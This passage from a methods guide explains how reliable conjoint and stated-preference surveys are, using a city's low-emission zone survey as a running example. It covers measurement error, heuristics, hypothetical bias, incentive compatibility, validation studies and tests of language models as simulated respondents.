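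Residents who struggle with the language or with numbers may also fail more often, so excluding those who fail can make the sample less representative of the city. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report separately how the results change without those who failed.

### How unreliable answers shrink effects

Random mistakes pull every marginal mean towards 50%. If respondents accidentally pick the wrong plan with probability τ, a plan that they would really choose with probability m wins with probability

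m(1 − τ) + (1 − m)τ = τ + (1 − 2τ)m

The AMCE is a difference between two marginal means, so the mistakes multiply it by 1 − 2τ. More respondents will make this smaller estimate more precise but no closer to the true value.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, offer a correction that requires only one repeated task. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement, r, is (1 − τ)² + τ². Rearranging gives

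1 − 2τ = √(2r − 1)

If 82% of residents give the same answer twice, then 1 − 2τ = √0.64 = 0.8, so τ is 10%. In the earlier example, residents chose 58% of plans with the exemption and 42% of those without it. Subtracting 0.1 from each share and dividing by 0.8 gives 60% and 40%, so the AMCE rises from 16 points to 20. The software guide *Correct Measurement-Error Bias* describes the same adjustment for marginal means and AMCEs.

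Clayton and colleagues also collected new data for eight prominent conjoint studies. They closely reproduced the published results, but found that much of the variation in individual answers was effectively random. Averages can therefore be reproducible even when many individual answers are not. In slides on the project, King (2025) reports more than 13 surveys, with 9,472 respondents and 137,785 answers.

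The correction also helps compare groups. In the earlier table, the marginal means for €20 plans were 62% for drivers and 54% for non-drivers. Carelessness could explain the whole difference if drivers never made mistakes and non-drivers picked the wrong plan a third of the time. But non-drivers would then choose the same plan in only 56% of repeated tasks, barely more than chance. If they did so much more often, the city could conclude that at least part of the difference was real.

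Repeating a task to estimate how often people make mistakes assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every task. People probably change their answers more often when they like two plans about equally, so the result may depend on which task the researcher repeats. Repetition also cannot reveal a consistent misunderstanding, because a resident who thinks the yearly cost is a one-off payment may make the same wrong choice both times.

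### Weighing the attributes or deciding on one

A respondent can be perfectly consistent and still ignore most of the profile. Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, analysed each person's choices separately and estimated the probability that the person used each of four strategies:

| Strategy | How the respondent chooses |
|---|---|
| Weighted additive | Weighs every attribute and picks the profile with the higher total |
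| Tally | Counts the attributes on which each profile has the preferred level, and picks the higher count |
| Take the Best | Decides on the most important attribute, and moves to the next only if the profiles tie |
| Guessing | Picks either profile with a probability of 50% |

The first strategy corresponds to an additive utility function. Tally and Take the Best are *heuristics*, shortcuts that ignore part of the information. Tally ignores differences in importance, and Take the Best usually ignores most attributes.

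Each respondent made 30 choices about which immigrants to admit to the United States, 30 about candidates in a Senate primary and 30 about climate policies. Every attribute had two levels. In the first experiment, Banavar and Bansak randomly varied whether two profiles could share a level or always differed on every attribute. These were the average results, rounded:

| | Profiles always differ | Profiles can share levels |
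|---|---|---|
| Take the Best | 54% | 45% |
| Tally | 14% | 13% |
| Weighted additive | 30% | 40% |
| Guessing | 2% | 2% |
| Changed strategy between topics | 67% | 76% |

Heuristics were the most common approach in both conditions, at 68% when the profiles always differed and 58% in the other condition. A second experiment, in which some respondents also rated each profile, replicated the findings. Kumar (2026) reports in *Most Americans take shortcuts on complex political issues* that the profiles had six attributes. The article presents 68% as the overall result, although it applies to only one condition.

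The preprint, *Classifying strategy use in multi-attribute subjective choice*, reports 3,762 respondents across the two experiments. It also finds that most people used heuristics, but the share who changed strategy between topics, about 60%, is somewhat lower than in the published results for the first experiment. Some apparent changes could be classification errors. If the model identified a person's strategy correctly 80% of the time in each topic, nearly half of the people who never changed strategy would still appear to have changed.

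Take the Best is also hard to distinguish from adding up very unequal weights. If a respondent gives six two-level attributes weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined. Adding them up therefore leads to the same choices as deciding by the most important attribute on which the options differ, so the classification cannot prove that people disregarded the other attributes. With only two levels, it also cannot show whether the same attribute would still decide the choice if the difference were smaller. Someone who always chooses a €20 plan over a €100 one might well accept an extra €5 for cleaner air.

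#### What happens to the trade-offs

If people really do decide on one attribute, a ratio of coefficients can look like a trade-off that nobody makes. Suppose 60% of residents always put cost first and 40% always put avoided admissions first, and everyone makes a mistake in one task out of ten. The city asks equal numbers of three kinds of question:

| Difference between the plans | Result |
|---|---|
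| Cost only | 90% choose the cheaper plan |
| Avoided admissions only | 90% choose the plan that avoids more |
| One is cheaper, the other avoids more admissions | 58% choose the cheaper plan |

When a logit model is fitted to these answers, the estimated willingness to pay (WTP) for 200 avoided admissions is 0.88 times the cost difference in the survey. The estimate is about €35 if the plans differ by €40 and about €71 if they differ by €80, even though residents make exactly the same choices, so it depends on the cost levels the researcher chose. Using several cost differences in one survey would help expose the problem, because residents' choices would not respond to the amount.

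In *Exploring heuristics and assessing their impact in discrete choice experiments* (2026), Marceta and colleagues tested how much such behaviour matters in three existing health surveys. They first asked clinicians and researchers which heuristics respondents were likely to use. They then fitted latent class models that assigned a particular heuristic to one group, for example by setting its coefficients for the ignored attributes to zero. Up to 22% of respondents probably used the tested heuristics. In a survey about antibiotics, including a group that looked only at the risk of side effects raised the estimated average willingness to pay by €15.63 per treatment for a drug that contributed little to antibiotic resistance.

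The 22% is compatible with the much higher figures from Banavar and Bansak. Marceta and colleagues tested for particular heuristics in each survey, whereas Banavar and Bansak assigned every respondent to one of four strategies, and the surveys differed in their subjects and designs. Setting a coefficient to zero is also ambiguous, since a patient may ignore antibiotic resistance to save effort or because it does not matter to them. A patient who ignores the price has no measurable WTP, so analysts need to say how they included such people in the average.

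#### A weighted rule that predicts better

*Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to find the opposite of Banavar and Bansak. Citizens' assemblies are panels of randomly selected members of the public who discuss a policy question. In two British surveys, 1,151 and 576 respondents chose which of two hypothetical members would represent them better. Each profile gave seven characteristics, such as age, gender and education, plus political alignment, concern about climate change, or both.

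Kalayci and colleagues then tested how well different rules predicted the choices of people whose answers they had not used to fit the rules:

| Rule | General assembly | Climate assembly, concern shown | Climate assembly, concern and party shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute only | 63.4% | 64.6% | 59.4% |
| Attributes in one shared order | 69.7% | 71.1% | 65.6% |
| Shared weights | 72.5% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
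| Weights that vary with the respondent's characteristics | 73.8% | 77.7% | 71.0% |

The rule with a shared order works like Take the Best, except that everyone considers the attributes in the same sequence. It did worse than shared weights in all three tasks, but that could happen even if nobody weighed the attributes. Suppose 40% of residents decide on cost alone, 30% on avoided admissions and 30% on the exemption. If one plan is cheaper and the other is better on the other two attributes, 60% choose the second plan. Shared weights of 4, 3 and 3 predict that plan and are right 60% of the time, while a shared order that starts with cost predicts the cheaper plan and is right 40% of the time.

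The weighted rule also had the advantage of using how far apart two people were in age, education or climate concern, while the ordered rule used only whether they matched. The study is good evidence that people don't all share one order of priorities, but it provides little evidence about whether individuals use heuristics.

Whether heuristics lead to bad choices may depend on who uses them. Lau and Redlawsk (2001) observed voters gathering information in a mock presidential campaign. Almost all of them used heuristics at times, particularly when the choice was complex. Heuristics generally made politically knowledgeable people more likely to vote correctly and novices less likely. Heuristics that work for experts may therefore still harm the choices of respondents in a survey of the general public.

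### Where people look and when they tire

Eye-tracking shows which parts of a profile respondents read. In *Using Eye-Tracking to Understand Decision-Making in Conjoint Experiments* (Jenke, Bansak and colleagues, 2020), students and local residents chose between presidential candidates in a laboratory at Duke University. The profiles had five, eight or eleven attributes, and each task had two or three candidates, so the tables ranged from 10 to 33 cells.

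People looked more often at the attributes that had larger effects on their choices. As the tables grew, they read more cells but a smaller share of them. With a third candidate, they tended to read more within each profile instead of comparing candidates attribute by attribute. The estimated effects remained fairly stable, which Jenke and colleagues attribute to people seeking out the new information that matters to them and skipping the rest.

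This supports using AMCEs to measure what respondents pay attention to, but it does not show how they combine what they read. Someone who decides on one attribute alone will look at it often, but so will someone who weighs several attributes and gives that one a large weight. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) also cautions that the eye-tracking results varied somewhat between designs, with some effects changing direction. It argues that attention to an attribute depends on how much it stands out in the survey, so the attribute may have a different influence on the real decision.

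More attributes can also make careful choices harder. Pachur (2022) found that people more often used strategies that allow no trade-offs when there were more attributes. Those who did weigh eight attributes took a long time and made many errors. Results from candidate surveys are more reassuring. In an earlier experiment, Bansak and his co-authors added filler attributes to the profiles, and the main estimates stayed stable, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a publisher of political science teaching materials.

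Fatigue seems to be a smaller problem than researchers might fear. A typical health survey gives each person about twelve tasks, while the eye-tracking study gave each person 120. Jenke and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment with many tasks, in which effects were only modestly smaller in the later ones. Banavar and Bansak found no systematic shift towards guessing or Take the Best in the last 30 of their 90 tasks.

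These results come largely from studies of American politics, and some participants sat in a laboratory, where they were less likely to give up or start doing something else. Elderly or ill residents whom a city surveys at home may not tolerate 90 tasks. Kalayci and colleagues included two ranking tasks per topic in their first survey but left them out of the analysis because the answers were much noisier than the pairwise choices. For lay respondents, a few more simple choices may be more useful than one long ranking.

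### Guesses about what the profile leaves out

Even attentive respondents may guess at what a profile omits, as in the earlier example of a survey that left out the cost. In *What Do We Learn From a Decade of Candidate Choice Conjoint Experiments?*, Coppock, Blyth and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 243 studies from 52 countries, with 434,079 respondents. The effects of most attributes shrank when the profiles also gave the candidates' policies, as would be expected if voters had been using race, gender or party to guess at policy positions. Partisans in the United States also typically preferred a candidate from the other party who shared their policy views to one from their own party who did not.

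The smaller effects probably have causes besides guessing. Respondents also divide their attention between policy positions and everything else in the profile, so an attribute may lose influence even if they inferred nothing from it. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* notes that when an experiment adds party to a profile, the change in another attribute's effect can reflect both respondents no longer guessing party from that attribute and an interaction between the two attributes.

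An open-ended question at the end of a survey can reveal attributes that the researchers missed. Kalayci and colleagues asked the 576 respondents in their second survey what else would help measure how well someone represented them. Almost a third (179) named something that the profiles did not show. The most common suggestions, from 27 people, were qualities such as listening and openness, which are hard to put in a table of characteristics. These answers show concerns that the coefficients cannot cover, but because the question was optional, the numbers do not measure how widely people share them.

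### Do people have preferences before the survey?

Most residents have never considered how many euros a year they would pay to prevent a stranger's hospital admission. Some psychologists argue that people asked such questions have no existing preference to report, so they construct one from whatever the question provides. The classic evidence is *preference reversal*, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated in 1971. Many people chose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, yet put a higher price on the second gamble. If they had been reporting a single existing ranking, they would have favored the same gamble both times.

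The strategy results partly support this argument. Allowing profiles to share levels raised the proportion of people who seemed to weigh every attribute, from 30% to 40%. Banavar and Bansak conclude that a survey's design can change how people choose, independently of their preferences about the options. If a wider cost range or a different question format also changes the estimated trade-off, the council has no obvious reason to treat the estimate from any one version as residents' true valuation.

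One reply is that the results are too stable for people to be making them up. The eight replications by Clayton and colleagues closely matched the originals, but people who construct their preferences from a questionnaire may construct the same ones when they see it again. Stability across different designs is stronger evidence, and the eye-tracking study found a fair amount of it, at least for presidential candidates. American voters have had years to form opinions about such candidates, so the result may not extend to low-emission zones.

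Another reply is that people often know how they make their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people made choices and described how they had made them, then compared these descriptions with the process that best explained the choices. Accuracy varied a good deal, but people were often highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. They were also more accurate than informed observers. This is evidence against the view that people are unaware of the reasons for their choices, although someone can know exactly how they reached a decision and still have formed the preference only a moment earlier.

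The economist Charles Plott suggested in the 1990s that people discover their underlying preferences through practice and feedback. On this view, early answers are poor guides to those preferences, but answers should become more consistent with experience, and different question formats should begin to give similar results. If preferences instead depend on the format, the results should remain different however much people practise. A survey offers no experience of living with the policy, so practice tasks can test only part of Plott's idea.

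The city can probably rely more on the direction of residents' preferences than on their exact size. Most residents presumably wanted lower bills and fewer hospital admissions before anyone asked them, but the survey may have done much more to shape a precise figure such as €40 for 200 admissions.

### Teaching, practice and discussion

Researchers can try to improve answers by informing respondents before the choice tasks begin. In the citizens' assembly surveys, for example, respondents could watch a short explanatory video and read an introduction to the subject. Researchers can use such material to explain each attribute, give risks as numbers of people out of 1,000, and remind residents that they would have to pay the stated cost every year.

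Giving people information may help more than asking them to think harder. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* describes two large experiments in which American adults gave their opinions on policies. Some received factual details of the policies, while others answered under conditions that required more mental effort. Only the details significantly weakened the influence of party cues. The experiments did not involve choice tasks, but they suggest that people take some shortcuts because they lack information, and that asking them to concentrate will not prevent this.

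Teaching respondents can also change the preferences the survey is supposed to measure. Residents may value clean air more after reading an introduction about children with asthma than after reading one about delivery drivers losing work. Even a balanced introduction leaves respondents better informed than the rest of the city, so their answers may be a better guide to what residents would want on reflection but predict a vote next month less accurately.

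Practice tasks interfere less with the content. Residents can try one or two choices, see an explanation if they pick a dominated plan, and then start the real survey. The practice plans may still influence what seems cheap or expensive later, so researchers should randomize them and exclude the practice answers from the estimation.

The city could test its training by giving it to a random half of respondents. Suppose the AMCEs without training are 12 points for the exemption and 16 for a €40 saving. If training raises them to 15 and 20, both have grown by a quarter. This suggests that people made fewer random mistakes. If they become 12 and 24, training has changed the balance between the attributes. Residents may have understood the cost better, or the material may have made cost more prominent. Asking residents to explain the attributes in their own words could help distinguish these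 explanations. Pearce and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out which methods best improve understanding.

In *deliberative valuation*, people discuss the plans before they choose. A group of residents might spend an afternoon questioning a doctor and a haulier, hear how the charge would affect their neighbours, and then complete the choice tasks privately. If people construct their preferences during the process anyway, deliberation gives them more time and better information for doing so. It also lets them raise considerations that the profiles omit.

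Discussion can also distort results, because confident speakers may sway a group and people who have time to attend may differ from other residents. Members of a group also influence one another, so their answers contain less independent information. If 200 people meet in groups of ten and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, the average of their answers is about as precise as an average from 105 independent respondents (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.1)).

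A fair test would randomly assign volunteers to one of three groups: one that receives information and discusses it, one that receives the same information without discussion, and one that gets neither. Everyone would then complete the same choice tasks, including one that is repeated. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of discussion, and the repeated task would show whether discussion made answers more reliable. If the trade-offs changed as well, the council would have to decide whether it wanted people's current preferences or the ones they form after talking to each other.

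## Whether survey choices match real choices

Residents who understand the plans and answer carefully may still choose differently when their choice affects a real bill. This gap between survey choices and choices with real consequences is called *hypothetical bias*. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that many economists once shared Anthony Scott's 1965 view: "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response." An early test, published in 1979, compared the prices hunters said they would accept for a goose-hunting permit with responses to actual cash offers. The stated prices were about 60% too high.

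Later estimates vary widely. Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, cite meta-analyses of willingness to pay, mostly from outside health, that found median biases of 25% to 300%. Surveys can also understate values. In several transport studies, people valued saving travel time less in surveys than their actual trips implied.

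Part of the variation comes from what researchers compare. A survey might overstate how many residents would accept a zone but correctly show how they trade admissions against the exemption. Coefficients can differ just because survey answers are noisier than real choices. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues note in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* that researchers understand the bias much less well for choice experiments than for surveys about a single proposal. They conclude that studies define it in too many ways to measure it consistently.

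One source of bias is respondents who ignore the cost. This shrinks the cost coefficient and inflates every estimate of willingness to pay, as Koetse argues in *Effects of payment vehicle non-attendance in choice experiments on value estimates*. Researchers have tried warning respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, a technique called "cheap talk", but Quaife and colleagues report mixed results. Many economists have concluded that researchers should instead give respondents a reason to answer truthfully.

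### When a truthful answer is the best strategy

A question is *incentive compatible* if respondents can never gain by answering untruthfully. Suppose the council asks residents to vote yes or no on one plan, at a cost of €60 a year. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012), which builds on work by Richard Carson and Theodore Groves, gives four conditions that together make this vote incentive compatible. The conditions are that residents care about the outcome, the council can make them pay, the vote concerns a single plan, and an extra yes vote never lowers the chance that the plan goes ahead and sometimes raises it.

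The proof compares a false vote with a truthful one. Let P be the probability that the zone goes ahead and U the resident's utility. Voting falsely changes expected utility by

[P(false vote) − P(true vote)] × [U(zone) − U(no zone)]

For a resident who wants the zone at that price, the second bracket is positive. Lying means voting no, which cannot raise the zone's chances, so the first bracket is zero or negative. For a resident who opposes the zone, both signs flip. The product is never positive in either case, so lying cannot help, however other people vote.

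The conditions concern what residents believe. If they expect the council to rely on donations, they may vote yes to get the zone started and then let others pay. If they are certain the council has already decided, their answers have no consequences for them, so they have no reason to be truthful. Economists call a survey *consequential* when respondents think their answers might affect the decision and that they would have to pay for the result. Johnston and colleagues point out that consequentiality is necessary for incentive compatibility but not sufficient.

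Repeated questions can give people a reason to answer strategically. Suppose a resident would pay up to €70 for the strict zone and sees it at €60 in one task and at €20 in another. The truthful answer is yes both times. But if the resident suspects that the council will charge whatever people accept, they may refuse the €60 version to make the €20 one more likely. The planners would then underestimate how much the resident values the zone.

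Vossler and colleagues prove that a series of yes-or-no votes can still be incentive compatible under stricter conditions. The authority may adopt at most one plan, each vote may affect the chances of only the plan being voted on, and every plan in the survey must be a policy the authority might adopt. A typical choice experiment breaks these conditions by design. The planners use all the answers to score all twelve plans, so every answer can affect the chances of every plan.

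Tasks with three or more options create another problem. A resident who likes plan A best and plan B second may choose B if A seems to have no chance, as voters do in three-candidate elections. Someone with no idea how others will answer may have no reason to do this. Even so, Vossler and colleagues say that truthful answers to these tasks would require much stronger assumptions, and they leave that case to future research.

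### Paying for trees in Quebec

Vossler and colleagues also tested the theory with 220 people in Quebec City. Each participant cast 12 yes-or-no votes on planting rows of trees on farmland. The projects varied in length (300, 600 or 1,000 metres), number of rows (one or three), location (by a stream or a road) and cost to the participant (C$10, C$25, C$50 or C$75). The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups:

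| Group | How the votes counted |
|---|---|
| Clear rule | A die picked one of the 12 projects, which went ahead with a probability equal to its share of yes votes |
| Less obvious rule | Every vote added a chip to a bag, coloured for a project or black for no project, and one draw decided |
| Unknown rule | Participants knew only that their votes would help decide which project might go ahead |
| Stated preference | No project could follow directly from the votes and nobody paid |

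In the first three groups, participants received C$100 in cash on arrival and had to pay their stated cost if a project went ahead. Three of the six paying sessions led to real plantings. The stated-preference group received C$50. Everyone was told that the government would see the results.

Willingness to pay did not differ significantly between the three paying groups, but it was higher in the stated-preference group:

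| Value of | Real payment, clear rule | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 extra metres | C$3.90 | C$6.30 |
| One extra row | C$12.48 | C$17.63 |
| Stream instead of roadside | C$9.75 | C$15.93 |
| A roadside planting of 600 metres and three rows | C$45.05 | C$59.63 |

The stated value of the whole planting was 32% too high. Vossler and colleagues note that earlier studies had found bias in totals, such as willingness to pay for a whole project, but little in the value of individual attributes. Here the values of length and rows were also significantly inflated, but the trade-off between them changed much less. An extra 100 metres was worth 0.31 rows to people who paid and 0.36 to people who did not. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a survey should measure how residents trade avoided admissions against the exemption more reliably than it measures the value of either in euros.

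The gap depended on whether people thought their answers mattered. In the stated-preference group, 30 of the 55 participants believed that the authorities would take their choices into account at least moderately. When Vossler and colleagues kept only these 30, willingness to pay no longer differed significantly from that of any paying group. This supports the theory, but a sizeable difference could go undetected in such a small group. Beliefs were also not randomly assigned, so participants who expected their choices to count may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

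There was little sign of strategic answering. Only one person in the stated-preference group reported voting differently because of how others might vote, compared with 13 of the 52 people who faced an unknown rule. Vossler and colleagues suggest that the link between survey and policy may be too unclear for people to exploit. They also warn that the result may not hold for hotly debated subjects. Strategic answers are probably more likely in a survey about a driving charge than in one about a row of trees. CIRANO, a research centre in Montreal, and the federal agriculture department funded the research.

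### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and voted by secret ballot. These votes are unusually useful for testing surveys because the leaflets show researchers what information voters had. With most real choices, researchers cannot tell which features people noticed.

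Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, recreated the decision in a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. They varied the seven attributes given in the leaflets, including origin, education and language skills, and randomly assigned each respondent to one of five designs, each with ten tasks. For the comparison, they used respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. They also ran one of the designs with students and staff at a university in Zurich.

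Origin mattered most in the real votes. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The table compares the survey estimates of 21 attribute effects with the effects in the real votes. The correlation is between two sets of rejection rates for the actual applicants, one implied by the survey and the other by the real votes.

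| Design | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Two in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | not possible |
| Two described in text | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| One in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| One described in text | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Two in a table, forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | not possible |

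The best design showed two applicants side by side and let respondents accept or reject each. It reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, even though a decade had passed and respondents might have wanted to hide prejudice. The average error of two points slightly overstates the design's accuracy, because most attributes had little effect in the real votes, and a survey that found no effect for them would also have come close. Correlation is a harder test, and this design also did best on it, at 0.75.

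The design that described a single applicant in text most resembled the real leaflet, but it showed no significant effect of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think respondents were less engaged when they had nothing to compare. Nearly three-quarters of them accepted every applicant, which pulls every estimated effect towards zero. Getting people to read the survey therefore mattered more than making it look like the real ballot.

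The university sample showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. A council that tested its low-emission plans on students could get similarly misleading results, even with a well-designed survey.

Even the best design implied that voters would reject only 21% of the actual applicants, whereas they rejected 37%. The survey identified which applicants would do worse but overstated support for all of them. Voters also gave up nothing personally by voting either way, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether surveys can measure willingness to pay.

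### Predicting health choices

Health researchers have compared predictions from choice experiments with what the same people later did, such as whether they had a vaccination. Quaife and colleagues pooled six such studies with 844 observations. In the pooled estimates, the models correctly predicted the choices of 88% of people who took up a service (*sensitivity*), but only 34% of those who declined it (*specificity*). The models wrongly predicted that about two-thirds of those who declined would accept.

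Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, updated the analysis with studies published up to July 2024. They pooled ten studies and found a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 52%. The specificity is higher than in the earlier analysis, but its 95% confidence interval (32% to 72%) overlaps the earlier one (23% to 46%) and results varied widely between studies, so the increase may not reflect better methods.

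Low specificity matters most when few people take up a service. If each pair of rates applied at every level of uptake, counting the people whom the models expected to accept would give these forecasts:

| Actual uptake | Forecast with the 2018 rates | Forecast with the 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 56% |
| 50% | 77% | 69% |
| 80% | 84% | 81% |

A planner might therefore conclude that most people want a service that only a fifth would use. Averaging people's predicted probabilities can give a more accurate forecast, because it doesn't count someone with a 55% chance of accepting as a certain yes.

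Zhang and colleagues also found higher sensitivity for prevention, such as screening, than for treatment, and higher specificity for surveys in clinics and hospitals. Specificity was also higher in models that allowed for differences between people, including in how they viewed opting out. With so few studies, these patterns could easily change.

Quaife and colleagues found that researchers often had data on real behaviour for only some of the people surveyed, which could also introduce selection bias. If those who accepted the service were easier to follow up, the models would look more accurate than they were. For a council, the main gap is that the 14 studies in the newer review tested only whether people acted. None tested estimated trade-offs or willingness to pay against behaviour.

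### The dispute over things people do not use

People may value the survival of a remote species, or fewer hospital admissions among strangers, without buying or visiting anything that would reveal it. Economists call these *non-use values*, and only stated preference methods can measure them. In 1989 a US appeals court ruled that compensation for environmental damage could include the value people place on a resource's existence. Large sums have depended on survey methods since then, and companies facing claims have funded much of the criticism of those methods.

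After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Exxon's consultants produced studies in which they argued that *contingent valuation* surveys could not reliably measure non-use values. In these surveys, respondents typically vote on one complete change at a stated cost. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) responded by convening an expert panel, which published guidelines in 1993. The panel advised presenting the question as an advisory referendum. Johnston and colleagues still regard this advice as fundamental, but note that the panel did not consider choice experiments.

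The dispute resumed after BP's *Deepwater Horizon* spill of 2010. BP funded the research for *Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (2017), edited by Kenneth Train and Daniel McFadden, whose logit model underlies most choice experiments. Its chapters criticise both contingent valuation and choice experiments, and the last, a legal opinion, urges public authorities to abandon such methods in damage claims. One of the book's strongest critics, the economist John Whitehead, discloses in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (2024) that he conducted a valuation survey for the State of Florida to support litigation against BP, although the survey was not used in court.

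#### The adding-up test

If people have consistent values, the value of a whole programme should equal the sum of the values of its parts, provided that each part is valued as an addition to those before it. Suppose one group of residents would pay €30 a year for a zone that avoids 100 admissions. A second group, told that they already have this zone and pay €30 for it, would pay another €25 to avoid 200 more. A third group should then pay about €55 for a zone that avoids all 300. If the third group would pay only €35, the council's estimate of the benefit depends on whether it asks about the zone in one step or two.

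William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Train ran such a test and found that the values did not add up. Whitehead published a comment in 2020, and they replied, pointing out a statistical error that he now calls embarrassing and alleging several other mistakes. In a 2024 working paper, he corrected the error, disputed the other alleged mistakes, and maintained that the failure does not appear with estimators that assume a shape for the distribution of willingness to pay. The original analysis used an estimator that makes no such assumption.

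Whitehead also argues that the data were too poor for the test. A key estimate of willingness to pay was $434, with a confidence interval from $234 to $2,062. An earlier study, whose questionnaire Desvousges and colleagues said they had used, gave $279 with an interval from $245 to $328. Estimates as imprecise as the first can hardly show whether the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole. But weak data do not show that the values are consistent either, so the dispute leaves the question open.

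A choice experiment cannot test whether the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole by checking its own part-worths. In an additive model, the value of going from 100 to 300 admissions always equals the value of going from 100 to 200 plus that of going from 200 to 300, whatever respondents choose. Testing this requires separate groups of respondents who each value a different part, as in the example.

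#### Sensitivity to amount and cost

People should also pay more for a larger amount of something they value, which economists check with a *scope test*. An external test compares groups who each see a different amount, while an internal test compares one person's answers about several amounts, as every choice experiment does. The chapter on scope in the BP-funded book counts only external tests, because people who see several amounts may be trying to look consistent. Whitehead objects that this leaves out most of the relevant literature, and that many results the chapter classes as mixed do pass under certain conditions. Johnston and colleagues think research has largely established that these surveys can show scope effects. The chapter's concern about consistency still has some force for choice experiments, because a respondent who sees 100 and 300 admissions side by side will almost certainly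 notice which is larger.

In another chapter, George Parsons and Kelley Myers found that some people kept saying yes as the cost rose to high levels, which inflates average willingness to pay. Whitehead, a critic of the book, calls this study well done and reports a similar problem in his own data. He estimated a 36% probability that respondents ignored the cost, and willingness to pay fell by half when he allowed for this. Because he and the book's contributors found the same fault, it is probably real, whoever paid for the research.

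McFadden argues in his chapter that people need practice with repeated questions before they can value something unfamiliar. Whitehead agrees, and says that he stopped relying on a single question in 2017. Incentive theory, however, favours a single vote. Researchers must therefore weigh the risk that people will answer a first question badly against the risk that they will answer a series strategically. The Quebec results suggest that strategic answers may be the smaller risk, at least for uncontroversial subjects.

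### Checking one survey method against another

Researchers can seldom observe patients choosing between exact risks of death, so they sometimes compare two survey methods instead. In the *threshold technique*, respondents choose between two treatments, one of which offers a greater benefit at a greater risk. The researcher then changes the risk until the respondent switches. *Different diseases, different needs*, a survey about gene therapy for rare inherited disorders, used the technique to find the highest risk patients would accept. If a patient accepts an extra risk of 4% but refuses 6%, their limit lies between the two. The technique measures each person's limit directly, but for only one risk at a time.

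Choice experiments are more common than threshold methods. Of the 60 studies of benefits and risks covered by the review *RISKY BUSINESS*, 43 used choice experiments and 11 used threshold methods. For *Means Can Be Deceiving*, Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026) worked with a group that included the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to compare the two methods. They surveyed 249 people about devices for restoring blood flow in peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries that supply the limbs. Each respondent completed both exercises, in varying order. The exercises measured how much extra risk of dying within five years, above a baseline of 8%, patients would accept for a lower risk of needing another procedure.

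The average limits from the two methods agreed, but Sutphin and colleagues report that individuals' results differed by more than two percentage points in 48.2% of cases. Such differences can cancel out in an average. If one patient's limit is 4% by the first method and 10% by the second, and another's is the reverse, both methods give an average of 7%.

Some of the disagreement may be statistical, because individual estimates from a choice experiment tend to lie close to the group average, while threshold answers can lie anywhere. Either way, a claim about the average patient is safer than a claim about the share of patients who would accept a given risk. Even where the methods agree, both may have hypothetical bias, because nobody in either exercise faced the risk.

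### Language models as respondents

Some researchers now ask whether language models could replace human respondents. A model can answer as if it were a 45-year-old driver on a low income, and using it costs far less than a survey. In September 2026, Hung and colleagues tested this on six published conjoint studies with 13 experimental set-ups, covering subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. For each human respondent, they created a simulated one with the same demographic characteristics and showed it the same profiles. They used five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Llama.

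The models did well only on the easier tests:

| What Hung and colleagues compared | Result |
|---|---|
| How often each attribute level appeared in chosen profiles | Close match in every set-up with every model |
| Which complete profiles were chosen | Mixed, with every model failing in three of the six studies |
| Choices of individual respondents | No model reached the required accuracy in any set-up tested |
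| Direction of the AMCEs | Usually right, or close to the required 70% agreement |
| Size of the AMCEs | Often wrong by 5 points or more |
| Differences between subgroups | Less reliable than the averages |

The first result is weaker than it looks, because random choices could also count as a close match. Suppose half of all plans include the exemption, and 58% of the plans that human respondents choose have it. For a program that chose at random, the figure would be 50%. On the scale that Hung and colleagues used, the two results differ by about 0.06, well below their limit of 0.3 for a close match.

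The errors in size are more serious for policy. A 5-point error is as large as the median AMCE in a set of 15 highly cited conjoint experiments. In the study of climate agreements, the models got the directions right but the sizes badly wrong. A city relying on them could learn that residents like the exemption, but not whether they like it enough to pay for it.

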